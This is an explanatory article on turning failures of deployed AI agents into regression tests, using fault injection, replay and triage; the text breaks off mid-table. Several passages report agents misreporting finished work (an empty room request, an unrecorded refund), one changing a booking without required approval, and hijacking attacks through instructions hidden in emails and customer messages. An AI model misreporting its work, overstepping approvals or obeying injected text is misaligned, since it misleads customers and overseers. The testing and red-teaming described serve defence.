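# Turning new failures of deployed AI agents into lasting regression tests, with mutation, chaos and dependency-failure testing

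## How deployed agents fail and what a regression test can preserve

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. Businesses use agents to issue refunds, change hotel bookings, update insurance claims and write software. Sooner or later, an agent in daily use fails in a way its developers never tested for. They can repair only that case, or they can turn it into a regression test, a check that every later version of the agent has to pass. Regression testing has long been routine in ordinary software. It is harder with agents because they may respond differently to the same request each time and can fail even when they appear to have succeeded.

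### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a function, such as one that cancels an order, and supplies its inputs. The harness runs the function and puts the result into the model's next prompt, and the model then writes another tool call or a message to the user. Many harnesses connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface. A dependency is anything outside the agent that it relies on, such as a tool, a database, the company that hosts the model or another agent.

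The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, model calls, tool calls and results in one run. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent says about it. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The guide also notes that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together, so a fault in either can make a run fail.

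### Failure without an error message

When a conventional program meets a condition it cannot handle, it usually throws an exception, which stops execution and shows where it stopped. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, contrast this with agents, which can fail silently and go on to produce a wrong or unsafe result. This happens because, in the loop just described, a tool's error reaches the model as more text in the prompt, and nothing forces the run to stop unless the harness steps in. The model may try again, pick another tool, or write the same closing message it would have written if the call had worked. Huo and colleagues also note that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a bad decision at step 7 may show only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it.

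Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test environment that runs agents on simulated business tasks and then inspects the records they leave behind. It opens with an example in which a traveller asks for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in. Such failures were common in a later, larger run described in Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, where about two in three failed attempts looked finished from the transcript and the tool log.

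### False success and unsafe continuation

The quiet-room run is a false success, meaning a task reported or graded as complete when the outcome shows that it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term for a mismatch between the agent's claim and the state of the environment. In one example, an airline agent announces a refund of $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. The definition here also covers grading, because an automatic grader that reads only the final message would pass the quiet-room run and mislead the developers. Advani worries that such failures spread unnoticed, because a crash or a refusal prompts somebody to act, while a customer who thinks the refund is on its way has no reason to call back.

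Unsafe continuation means taking further actions after an error or unknown result that called for stopping, checking or asking. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 596 agent traces for testing how well auditors spot risky steps, describes a payment service that times out, leaving it unclear whether the payment went through, and an agent that arranges shipment anyway. Continuing after an error is often sensible, though, as when an agent finds one address lookup down and uses another. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which deals with when agents should hold back, calls for halting after a tool failure only when the task strictly needs the broken tool and no other tool or order of steps would safely do the job.

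Wang and colleagues label an action and the later report about it separately when they occur at different steps. This matters because an agent can take a wrong action without misreporting it, or misreport a correct one, and the two faults may need different repairs. In 15 of 20 attempts at one of Microsoft's tests, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed a $1,450 hotel booking without the manager's approval that company policy required, and accurately told the traveller it had made the change.

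### An invented incident: one refund, two payments

The following incident is invented, but its core comes from an example in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026). In that example, a payment succeeds but the reply is lost, so a retry makes the payment again. The paper distinguishes the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server.

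An online shop runs a customer-service agent with a tool that sends payment requests to a refund service. A customer asks for a $40 refund that the shop owes her.

| Step | What the agent sees or does | What the refund service has paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for a $40 refund | Nothing |
| 2 | The agent requests a $40 refund; the reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout | $40 |
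| 3 | The agent sends the same request again without checking; this time a success reply arrives | $80, in two refunds |
| 4 | The agent tells the customer that it has issued one refund of $40 | $80, in two refunds |

Step 3 is unsafe continuation. When a request times out after it has been sent, the service may or may not have paid. Mansoor and colleagues count this among the hardest cases for an agent, because it has no reliable signal of which happened. The agent in the shipping example treated an unknown payment as a success, while the refund agent treats one as a failure. Another attempt would be justified if the payment had failed. But both agents act on a guess, when checking the service's records would have shown whether the payment went through.

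Step 4 is a false success. The shop owed one $40 refund and has paid two, so the task did not end in the required state, and the statement to the customer is false. This can happen without deceit. The agent received one success reply and reported one refund, which looks reasonable judged by its own trace. A careless check that tests only whether a $40 refund exists for this order would also pass.

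If the network had lost the original request on its way to the service, instead of the reply on its way back, the agent would have seen the same timeout, sent the same retry and written the same message. But the service would have paid exactly once, and the message would have been true. So the blind retry is a fault even when it does no harm, and a team that looks only at outcomes will miss it in those cases.

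### Regression tests and capability tests

A regression test checks that working or repaired behaviour still works after a change, while a capability test measures what an agent can newly do. Anthropic's guide distinguishes them by expected pass rate. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, on tasks the agent struggles with, leaving room for improvement. Regression tests should pass nearly always, so a drop signals that something has broken. Once an agent passes a capability test most of the time, the test can move into the regression suite to check whether the agent can still do the task reliably.

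A test built from an incident becomes a regression test more directly. It fails at first because the fault is still there, and once the fault is repaired, it must keep passing.

An agent can break because of a change its own developers didn't make. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an agent routes 93% of customer-support tickets correctly on Monday. By Wednesday, the model's provider has updated it without notice, and the agent routes only 71% correctly. No test catches the drop, and the team learns of it from a surge of complaints. A team that runs its regression tests only when its own code changes would not have run them in response to this update.

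The regression test for the refund incident starts from a fixture, the stored inputs, replies and environment state from which a run begins. This fixture contains an order with $40 owing and a stand-in refund service that pays and then drops its reply. An oracle, the rule that decides whether the run passed, then checks that the service's records show exactly one refund of $40 and that the agent's message agrees with them. The test preserves one property, a single payment despite a lost reply, but not the agent's wording or exact steps. It also does not cover a gift-card tool that may have the same weakness. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), which presents a tool that turns recorded agent runs into tests, describes the same limit, that each recording exercises one input.

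### Why ordinary regression testing does not carry over unchanged

In ordinary software, a tester can often choose a fixed input, write down the expected output and compare it with the actual output. This method fails for agents in three places.

Chawla and Koul point out that language models do not reproduce their output exactly even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. A test may therefore pass and later fail with no change to the agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that on ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of individual attempts but got only 47.53% of the tasks right on all 20 tries. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence. Ma and colleagues argue that one failed case, which would be enough to establish a regression in ordinary software, is not enough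 here, and that testers should look at groups of related cases instead. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression tests to run, builds on this argument.

The live data and services that an agent's tools use also change. By the time an engineer investigates the double refund, the accounts department may have recovered the extra $40 and the refund service may be responding promptly again. The same request then produces a different run and no failure. Teams deal with this by recording the incident and replaying parts of it, or by building stand-ins for the services involved. Huo and colleagues find that current tools offer limited support for controlling or replaying the parts of a run that vary.

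Finally, an agent can complete a task correctly in many different ways. Microsoft's engineers describe a test for the quiet-room task that requires four tool calls in a fixed order: fetch the booking, fetch the customer profile, change the booking, and update the support ticket. An agent that looks at the ticket first, or skips a profile lookup it doesn't need, fails the test even if it does the job properly. Anthropic takes the same view of such tests and prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Even the definition of a good result can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's judgement, served the customer better than the expected answer.

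Huo and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that many failures are visible only in the trace, and they want test tools that can make assertions about the steps themselves. The refund incident suggests they are right, since a blind retry that happens to do no harm leaves no sign in the outcome. A test can reconcile the two positions by forbidding only a second payment request before any check on the first. The agent may then read the service's records, hand the case to a person, or resend the request in a form that the service recognises as a duplicate. Microsoft's advice allows for such a test, because it reserves checks on tool calls for tasks that require or prohibit a specific action.

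### Looking for failures before users meet them

A regression test based on an incident is written only after the failure has affected someone. Testers can look for failures in advance with four older methods from software and hardware testing. Fault injection deliberately causes an error at a chosen point, such as a lost reply from the refund service, to see how the agent responds. A chaos experiment injects faults into a running system to test a stated prediction about its normal behaviour, for instance that no order ever receives more than one refund while the payment network is slow. Mutation testing makes copies of the system, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a missing check before a retry, to see whether the tests detect it. Combination testing combines conditions that earlier tests tried only one at a time, because some failures occur only when two or more are present.

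Agent developers so far write few tests for security, performance, resilience and similar qualities. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered these qualities, and most of those were about security.

### From incident to release check

The work runs in roughly this order, with the refund as the example.

1. The team collects the failure. A complaint or an accounting check turns up the second payment, and an engineer finds the trace that belongs to it.
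2. The team decides whether the failure is novel, meaning that no existing test or known list of risks covers its failure mode, the mechanism that different incidents can share. Here the mechanism is a blind retry after an unknown result, and the $40 is incidental.
3. An engineer reproduces the failure from a fixture, with the lost reply built in.
4. The engineer writes an oracle that reads the refund service's records and does not take the agent's word for anything.
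5. The team runs the test on the faulty agent, where it should fail, and on the repaired one, where it should pass. Chawla and Koul also try it on harmless edits, which a good test lets through.
6. Because results vary, the team repeats the runs and settles beforehand how many failures it will tolerate. For a double payment that number may well be zero.
7. The team looks for relatives of the failure by injecting other faults, trying new combinations, and planting small defects to see whether the test catches them.
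8. The test joins the release check, which runs whenever the model, the prompts, the tools or the harness change, and also on a schedule, for the changes that nobody announces.

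## Collecting failures and choosing which become tests

A customer who is refunded $80 instead of the $40 she was owed has little reason to complain. A shop that relies on complaints may therefore never learn of the double refund, but a routine check of its accounts would find it. Every way of collecting failures misses some, so teams combine several.

### Where failures come to light

User reports reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, and they come with a real example. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with the bug tracker and the support queue. It also warns that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong.

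*Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how Zapier collected feedback on agents that people without technical training set up for their business processes. Few users clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but more responded once the product asked, right after a run finished, whether it had done what they expected. The team also looks for indirect signs. A user who switches an agent on after testing it is probably satisfied, and one who rewords the same request or swears at the agent probably isn't.

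Users also notice failures that automatic checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent system with more than 4,000 unit tests. In one, a model was given an error page among the material it was summarising, and it confidently reported a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output, which took from 13 hours to 60 days. That share is weak evidence about automatic checks in general, because Wu included only incidents that such checks had already missed.

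Reading a sample of traces can turn up failures that nobody reported. A random sample has no bias towards known problems, but it easily misses rare ones. A failure that affects one run in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 random traces. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare targeted methods. Picking the slowest runs, or those with the most tool calls, may select traces for reasons unrelated to quality. A classifier that flags likely failures favours known kinds. Husain and Shankar therefore advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

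Automatic alerts cover every run and arrive quickly, but they respond to signals such as error rates, which are noisy and don't show whether the task succeeded. An alert on timeouts would flag the refund incident along with many harmless delays. (A later section covers detectors built for false success.) Alerts can also break unnoticed. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months.

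Red-team exercises, which are planned attempts to make the agent misbehave, find failures that ordinary users would rarely trigger. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. An exercise like this shows that an attack is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it, and it isn't designed to find everyday mistakes such as a blind retry.

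### What to save at once

The team should save the evidence as soon as somebody flags a failure, because the services involved will soon have changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) propose overlapping lists of what to record. The second paper drew on 23 experts. The table applies their main items to the refund incident.

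| What to save | In the refund incident |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, prompts, harness and tools | Whatever was live that day, including the provider's name for the model version |
| Settings, such as temperature and random seeds | The values sent with each model call |
| Everything the model read, including memory and retrieved documents | The customer's message and the shop's refund policy |
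| Each tool call with its inputs, reply and errors | Both refund requests, the timeout and the later success reply |
| The state of the environment before, during and after the run | Refund records showing no payment, then one, then two |
| Times and identifiers | When each payment and the timeout occurred, and which request caused which payment |
| The identity and permissions behind each call | The account that the agent used and its refund limit |

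The environment's state is the easiest item to lose. The refund agent's trace, for instance, has no record of the first payment. Nobody can recover the state from before the agent acted unless the harness takes snapshots or the refund service keeps a history of changes. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number in place of a copy for reference documents, but they want a full copy of any memory the agent can overwrite.

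Wilinski and Balocco log data in the same format the agent uses while running, so a trace can supply a test's inputs without conversion. Wu would add to every incident report how long the failure went unnoticed and who discovered it.

Logs also expire. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attack planted gradually may take longer to surface. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins or the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases.

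### Removing personal data without losing the failure

Complete logs contain names, addresses and sometimes passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators. A test suite should also contain only redacted data, because many engineers can read it.

Careless cleaning can remove details that a test needs to reproduce the failure. In the refund incident, the order number appears in both the tool calls and the refund service's records. If an engineer blanks it out, the test can no longer match payments to orders. Two systems that prepare training data show how to avoid this. *TrajLong* (2026) gives a repeated value the same replacement throughout a trace, which preserves references between messages and tool calls. *CuratorKIT* (2026) also uses realistic fake values, because replacing "John Smith" with a bare label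 damages the structure of the document. It starts a new set of replacements for each sample so nobody can link a person across samples, and by default it leaves dates unchanged because they often carry meaning.

Even consistent replacement can change what a model does. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing names and locations with labels lowered scores by 0.22 to 0.47, depending on the model, on a task that required combining facts from several documents. On another task, scores consistently rose. An engineer should therefore rerun the cleaned case and confirm that it still fails. Replacement names have to be as easy to confuse as the originals. If an agent confused Jon Smith with John Smith, for example, renaming them Peter Brown and Maria Lopez removes the cause of the failure.

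*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design that replaces personal data with placeholders before the prompt reaches the model. The logs then contain exactly the text the model read, and nobody has to clean them afterwards. However, the live agent also has to work with the placeholders, which may affect its performance.

Passwords and access keys need dummy versions that grant the same permissions in the test environment. Some traces are too sensitive to clean, and *TrajLong* discards any that involve internal documents. A team can still rebuild those failures with invented data. An Anthropic course includes such a test for an insurer's software, which must not log customers' details. The test uses an invented insurance claim with a name and phone number in a free-text field. A coding agent that logs the whole response fails, even though the insurer's own policy script finds nothing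 wrong because it looks only for fields tagged as personal.

### A triage procedure

Collection produces more failures than a team can turn into tests. The following order works for most of them.

1. Confirm the failure against the outcome. A user may be complaining about a correct refusal, and an automatic grader may have rejected a valid solution. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that improves small models using their failures in production, accepts a case only when it has confirmed the behaviour as wrong and has a corrected answer.

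2. Group it with similar failures. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, have someone who knows the business read each trace and note the first thing that went wrong, since later errors often follow from it. That person then sorts the notes into categories and counts them. Husain and Shankar suggest annotating at least 30 traces before accepting an AI agent's suggestions, and stopping when new traces no longer reveal new categories. About 100 varied traces is their working figure.

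3. Decide whether the failure mode is new, using a test such as the one in the next part of this section.

4. Rank it by harm and likely recurrence. In one set of experiments, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* found that attackers could make an agent send a harmless email more easily than they could make it steal and delete a user's files. A ranking by frequency alone would put those two in the wrong order.

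5. Assign an owner. In Anthropic's course, the team responsible for the incident writes the test, and managers track how long each incident takes to become a permanent one.

Grouping takes the most judgement. Wu first sorted incidents by the file or job that had failed, then dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated places. Each group also depends on a guess about the cause, which may be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) checks these guesses by turning each one into new tasks that an agent can run. In the refund case, an engineer could drop the reply from another payment tool and see whether the agent retries blindly there too. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that also searches earlier traces whenever a reviewer identifies a new pattern.

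### Deciding whether a failure is new

Incidents that look different can share a cause, and incidents that look alike can need different repairs. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares cases by giving each one three labels.

The mechanism is how the fault enters, with five options:

- ambiguity: several candidates fit, and the agent picks one without asking
- staleness: a value was correct when the agent read it but has since changed
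- gap: necessary information is missing, and the agent goes on without it
- substitution: the agent finds the right source but uses the wrong item or field from it
- over-trust: the agent accepts an outside claim without checking it

The position is the stage of the run where the fault occurs: fetching information, turning it into tool-call inputs, choosing an action, or checking the result. The scenario is a short free-form label for the kind of fact that determines which action is right, such as a person's role or the legal jurisdiction.

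A case is new if no existing test has the same mechanism and position. If an existing test matches on both, a language model compares the scenarios, and the case still counts as new if a safety rule written for the old scenario would not apply to the new one.

The refund incident is a gap at the checking stage, and its scenario is whether a payment went through. The same labels fit the agent that arranged shipment after a payment timed out. That seems right, because the same rule covers both cases, which is that the agent should find out what happened to the payment before doing anything that depends on it. However, none of the four positions covers the agent's final message, so a team that wants to classify false success would need to add a fifth.

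Chen and colleagues used the scheme to study how much existing safety benchmarks miss. Their system, SafeAudit, has a language model list realistic sequences of tool calls and where each could go wrong, then write test cases from them. To measure what a benchmark already covers, they turned its cases into short rules for the agent, 7 to 20 per environment. They added these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and counted the new cases that remained unsafe after the last rule.

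The SafeAudit paper reports tests of 500 generated cases in each of 12 environments, drawn from three benchmarks, with three small models. The share of cases still unsafe ranged from 5.6% to 78% and averaged about 31%. SafeAudit found more of these cases than either of two simpler generators in 31 of the 36 combinations of model and environment. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases counted as new under the three-label test. However, the introduction puts novel patterns at about 11%, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

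The rule test measures the agent as well as the benchmark. In the email environment of one benchmark, 45% of cases stayed unsafe with Qwen3-32B but 9.8% with GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-5 being better at applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. A case may therefore be unsafe because the agent failed to follow a relevant rule, even if the benchmark had covered the problem. The study still gives good reason to expect gaps in a test suite, but its percentages won't apply to today's stronger models.

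### Turning a successful attack into a test

Most red-team findings are reported as the text of an attack that succeeded. In agent hijacking, that text contains instructions that an attacker hides in an email, file or web page the agent reads during a legitimate task. The obvious regression test, which replays the same text, can pass while the weakness remains.

CAISI showed how misleading this can be with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts. Red-teamers then developed new attacks against that model, and the best one succeeded in 81% of attempts on tasks they had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. The model is old, but the later competition also found that some families of attack worked across many models and settings.

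A test should therefore describe the class of attack, meaning how untrusted text reaches the agent and which action the agent must not take as a result. The oracle checks whether the agent took that action, whatever wording led to it. The engineer varies the wording and the task, and withholds some variants from whoever writes the fix, so that the fix can't just match known phrases.

Each such test needs a matching harmless case. An agent that refuses to open any email would pass every test of email attacks but be useless at its job. The harmless case gives the agent the same task and a similar email without an attack, and requires it to finish the work. Anthropic learned the value of these pairs while testing web search in its Claude app. Checking only whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions the model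 should answer from what it already knows.

### Starting with a few dozen cases

Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early in development, each change to an agent tends to have a large effect, which a small suite can detect. A mature agent may need more and harder tasks to reveal smaller effects. The guide also says that each task should be one where two experts, working separately, would agree on whether a run passed.

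Zapier's team tries to make turning an interesting trace into a test nearly effortless, ideally a single click. It groups failures to see which tools and interactions cause the most trouble, and works on those first. Early on, the team made the mistake of writing many tests that checked only whether the agent's next step matched the one the existing model had taken. Stronger models later scored worse on these tests because they reached the same goals through different steps. Wilinski and Balocco now use such narrow tests mainly to fix specific failures, and they warn against turning every successful run into one.

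In a review of 15 incidents in Wu's system, its checks had prevented none of them in advance, but the checks derived from those incidents blocked 87% of regressions. These figures are a rough guide because they come from one case, and Wu and an AI assistant both ran the system and classified the incidents.

### When a failure needs a different remedy

Some agent failures have nothing to do with the model's decisions. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models, and traced the main difficulties to the surrounding environment, configuration and deployment. An ordinary unit test can check for such faults without calling a model, and it gives the same result every time. For example, one program in Wu's system required every model reply to have a fixed number of lines, and it broke when the model left one out. A unit test can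 reproduce this by giving the program a reply with a missing line. The test has to reflect real conditions, though. Another component in the same system looked for a file in the wrong places for five days while its unit tests passed, because the tests were written with the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

Other failures require changing the agent's permissions. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the causes of incidents. If an agent deleted customer records and its job never requires deletion, the team should remove that permission and write an ordinary test to check that the system refuses deletion requests from the agent. This protection holds whatever the model outputs, whereas an agent test only samples the model's behaviour.

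Minor or unclear failures may need no test yet. *Error Analysis for LLM Applications*, a guide from the tracing-software company Langfuse, advises teams to decide whether to fix each category of failure, measure it with an automatic evaluator or just monitor it. If two experts can't agree on what the agent should have done, the team has to settle the policy before anyone can write an oracle.

An incident can also need more than one kind of test. If developers change the refund service to recognise a repeated request and pay only once, an ordinary test of the service can guard against the second payment. If the service's reply is lost, the agent may still misreport what happened, and catching that requires an agent test.

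## Reproducing a failure and recording it as a repeatable test

After choosing the double refund as a test case, an engineer first has to reproduce it. The engineer reruns the case to see how often it fails, changes one element at a time to find the cause, removes whatever isn't needed to trigger the failure, and stores the rest as a fixture.

### Rerunning the case

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a failure recurs when a task is rerun. They ran three multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task, on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failed runs. When they restarted from the beginning, the same failure appeared in 67.97% of reruns, but only 41.42% of cases reproduced it in all three reruns. Restarting completed only 6.90% of the tasks within three attempts, so few of the other reruns succeeded.

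A rerun can therefore end in the same failure, a different failure or a success, and the engineer should count each outcome separately. If the agent refunds the wrong order, for example, the run has failed but provides no evidence about the blind retry.

A success can also mislead. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the agents never found the weather records. In a rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The grader passed the answer, although the agents still hadn't found the records. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

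Their tool, SymTrace, reproduces failures more reliably by recording every reply from the model and the tools. On replay, it restarts the system, feeds it the recorded replies up to the step where the failure began, and lets the rest run live. This raised single-run reproduction to 80.78%, and reproduction in all three runs to 52.43%. The gain over a plain restart was about 10 percentage points when only two or three recorded steps came before the failure, and about 26 points when there were nine or more.

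The live part still varies. In one case, Wikipedia's servers replied normally to the original run but returned an error for too many requests during the replay. The percentages are approximate because a language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit found that it sometimes missed a match.

### Testing a suspected cause

A trace shows what came before a failure, which is not always what caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call does the damage, but it follows mechanically from the decision to pay, so fixing only the call may leave the bad decision in place.

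Shah's method holds constant all the steps before a chosen one, then has the model redo that step and everything after it many times. If the share of bad outcomes changes, the step may matter. But an irrelevant early step can appear to matter, because redoing it also redoes the later step that caused the failure. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step where a redo still measurably changes the share of bad outcomes.

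Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong, and testing one step at a time can't divide the blame between them. For these failures, Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps, with some held fixed and some redone. In an artificial three-step case that failed only when the first two steps both went wrong, those two steps received 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and the third received almost none. Shah checked both methods only on artificial cases where the answer was known.

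For the double refund, the engineer can restart the run just before the second payment request and make one change per batch of runs. One batch adds an instruction to check before repeating a payment, another rewords the timeout message to mention that the payment may have gone through, and another swaps the model. A further batch changes nothing and serves as the control. If the failure appears in 70% of unchanged runs, a single clean run after an edit would happen 30% of the time even if the edit did nothing. (A later section covers how many runs are enough.)

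*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test. A language model reads the trace, guesses which step went wrong and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The system then restores its saved state, keeps the earlier steps and runs the remaining steps three times with the edit. A guess counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction and still made little progress. Of 99 guesses tested on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 16 were validated, 5 partly validated, 21 refuted and 57 inconclusive.

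Many of the cases were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. In one, the new instruction told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved PDF handling, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

Ma and colleagues' validation rule doesn't include unedited runs from the same starting point, so some of the 16 may have been lucky. *CausalFlow* (2026) is more exposed to luck because it counts a step as responsible if any one of several proposed corrections leads to success, and each extra proposal adds another chance of a lucky success. Luan and colleagues did include a comparison, in which a single intervention repaired 20.15% of cases at a step that showed symptoms of the failure, against 3.73% at a random step. But the targeted intervention also came with advice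 suited to the symptom, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of giving good advice.

To improve its diagnosis, the method in *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks a suspect step, replays the run with a patch designed for that diagnosis, and uses a changed outcome as evidence in the final attribution. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Lin and colleagues also tried placebo patches and patches at the wrong step, which help rule out luck.

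Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should claim an event in an agent's history caused a failure without running this kind of experiment or using a method validated against such experiments. They also warn that an edited history must match the state of the world. If the engineer deletes the first payment request from the refund agent's history but leaves the first $40 payment in the refund service's records, the agent faces a situation that the edited history could not have produced. The engineer can then learn little about the incident from the agent's behaviour.

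### Repeating the same fault after a repair

To test a repair, the engineer has to reproduce the same fault, because a run without it would end in one refund whether or not the repair worked.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a tool that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and makes up to three runs of the same task:

1. In the clean run, the agent calls its real tools and AgentCheck stores every reply.
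2. In the faulted run, AgentCheck serves the stored replies but alters one of them, for example by replacing it with a timeout.
3. In the mitigated run, the agent has the proposed repair and AgentCheck alters the same reply in the same way.

If the agent makes a call that has no stored reply, AgentCheck sends the call to the real tool. Mazumder and Lia therefore advise using AgentCheck only with read-only tools or in a sandbox.

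In one example, an agent uses a tool to check whether a schedule written in cron, a format for timed computer jobs, is valid. In the clean run, the tool returns a result and the agent reports it. In the faulted run, the call times out, but the agent still says the schedule is valid. The fix is a wrapper that repeats failed calls. In the mitigated run, the same timeout occurs, the wrapper repeats the call, and the agent reports the tool's result.

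Mazumder and Lia tested repairs on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five agent set-ups they tried. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 of 10 scenarios to 10 of 10. Retries did not help with out-of-date information, where the score went from 4 to 3, because a stale reply contains no error to trigger a retry.

Retries also raised the score on permission errors from 3 to 10, but that gain is suspect because AgentCheck applies the fault to only one numbered call. The repeated call gets a normal reply, whereas a real refusal would usually persist. The timeout result doesn't carry over to payments. Checking twice whether a schedule is valid does no harm, but the same retry wrapper around the refund tool would automatically repeat refunds after a timeout, which is the fault that paid the customer twice.

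AgentCheck reports a fix as confirmed when every check that failed in the faulted run passes in the mitigated run. The verdict does not depend on checks that passed in the faulted run, so a fix could break one of them and still be confirmed. Mazumder and Lia say the verdict applies only to one injected fault in one scenario.

### Removing what the failure does not need

A trace from daily use contains many details unrelated to the failure. Keeping them makes the test slower and more expensive, and the test can break if one of them later changes.

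Delta debugging is a standard method for shrinking a failing case. As *DDOR* (2026) and *SkillReducer* (2026) describe it, the method divides the input into parts, tests whether the failure still occurs with only one part or with everything except that part, and discards what isn't needed. It repeats this with smaller parts until removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear. *DDOR* uses the method to find the few words that make a model refuse a harmless prompt.

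Suppose the refund trace has eight removable elements: a greeting, a question about delivery times, the order lookup, the shop's refund policy, a note from an earlier chat, the refund request, the lost reply and a plea to hurry. Neither half produces the failure alone, because the first lacks the request and the second lacks the order details. The engineer then tries removing each pair of elements in the order listed. The greeting and the delivery question can go, but removing any of the other three pairs stops the failure. Removing elements one at a time then shows that the policy, the old note and the plea can go too, which leaves the order lookup, the refund request and the lost reply.

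Delta debugging requires knowing whether each smaller case still fails, and a single run of an agent doesn't reliably show that. If the full case fails in 70% of runs, the engineer may wrongly conclude from one clean run that a removed element was essential, so each candidate needs several runs. The plea to hurry might also raise the failure rate without being necessary for the failure, in which case keeping it makes the test more sensitive. The check must test for the same failure, two payments after a lost reply, or the reduction may end up isolating a different fault that is easier to trigger.

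### Restoring the starting state

What remains goes into the fixture, along with the environment's starting state. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, shows how to recover that state when nobody saved it. It works backwards from each real trace to the records that must have existed beforehand, such as a particular user account, and loads them into simulated tools. Without this step, a simulated tool may fail only because it lacks the account the agent asks for.

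A saved state can look complete and still fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. They used a fixed script instead of a model, so model randomness could not affect the results. The restored copies matched the saved data exactly and agreed with each other every time. Yet they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

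The saved data omitted the position in the random-number sequence that decided which calls would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every restored run matched the original. Comparing only two restored copies would have missed the problem, and so would checking only the final grades, which never differed. The fixture therefore needs at least one comparison with the original run.

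### Four kinds of repeatable test

With the case reproduced and reduced, the engineer decides which parts of the test come from the record and which run live.

| Kind of test | Comes from the record | Runs live | Changes it can detect | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | All replies from the model and tools | The code that connects them | Faults in how that code reads replies and passes them on | Any effect of a new model, prompt or tool |
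| Recorded tool replies with a live model | Tool replies | The model and its prompt | A different decision based on the same information | Faults in the tools, and the effects of calls that nobody recorded |
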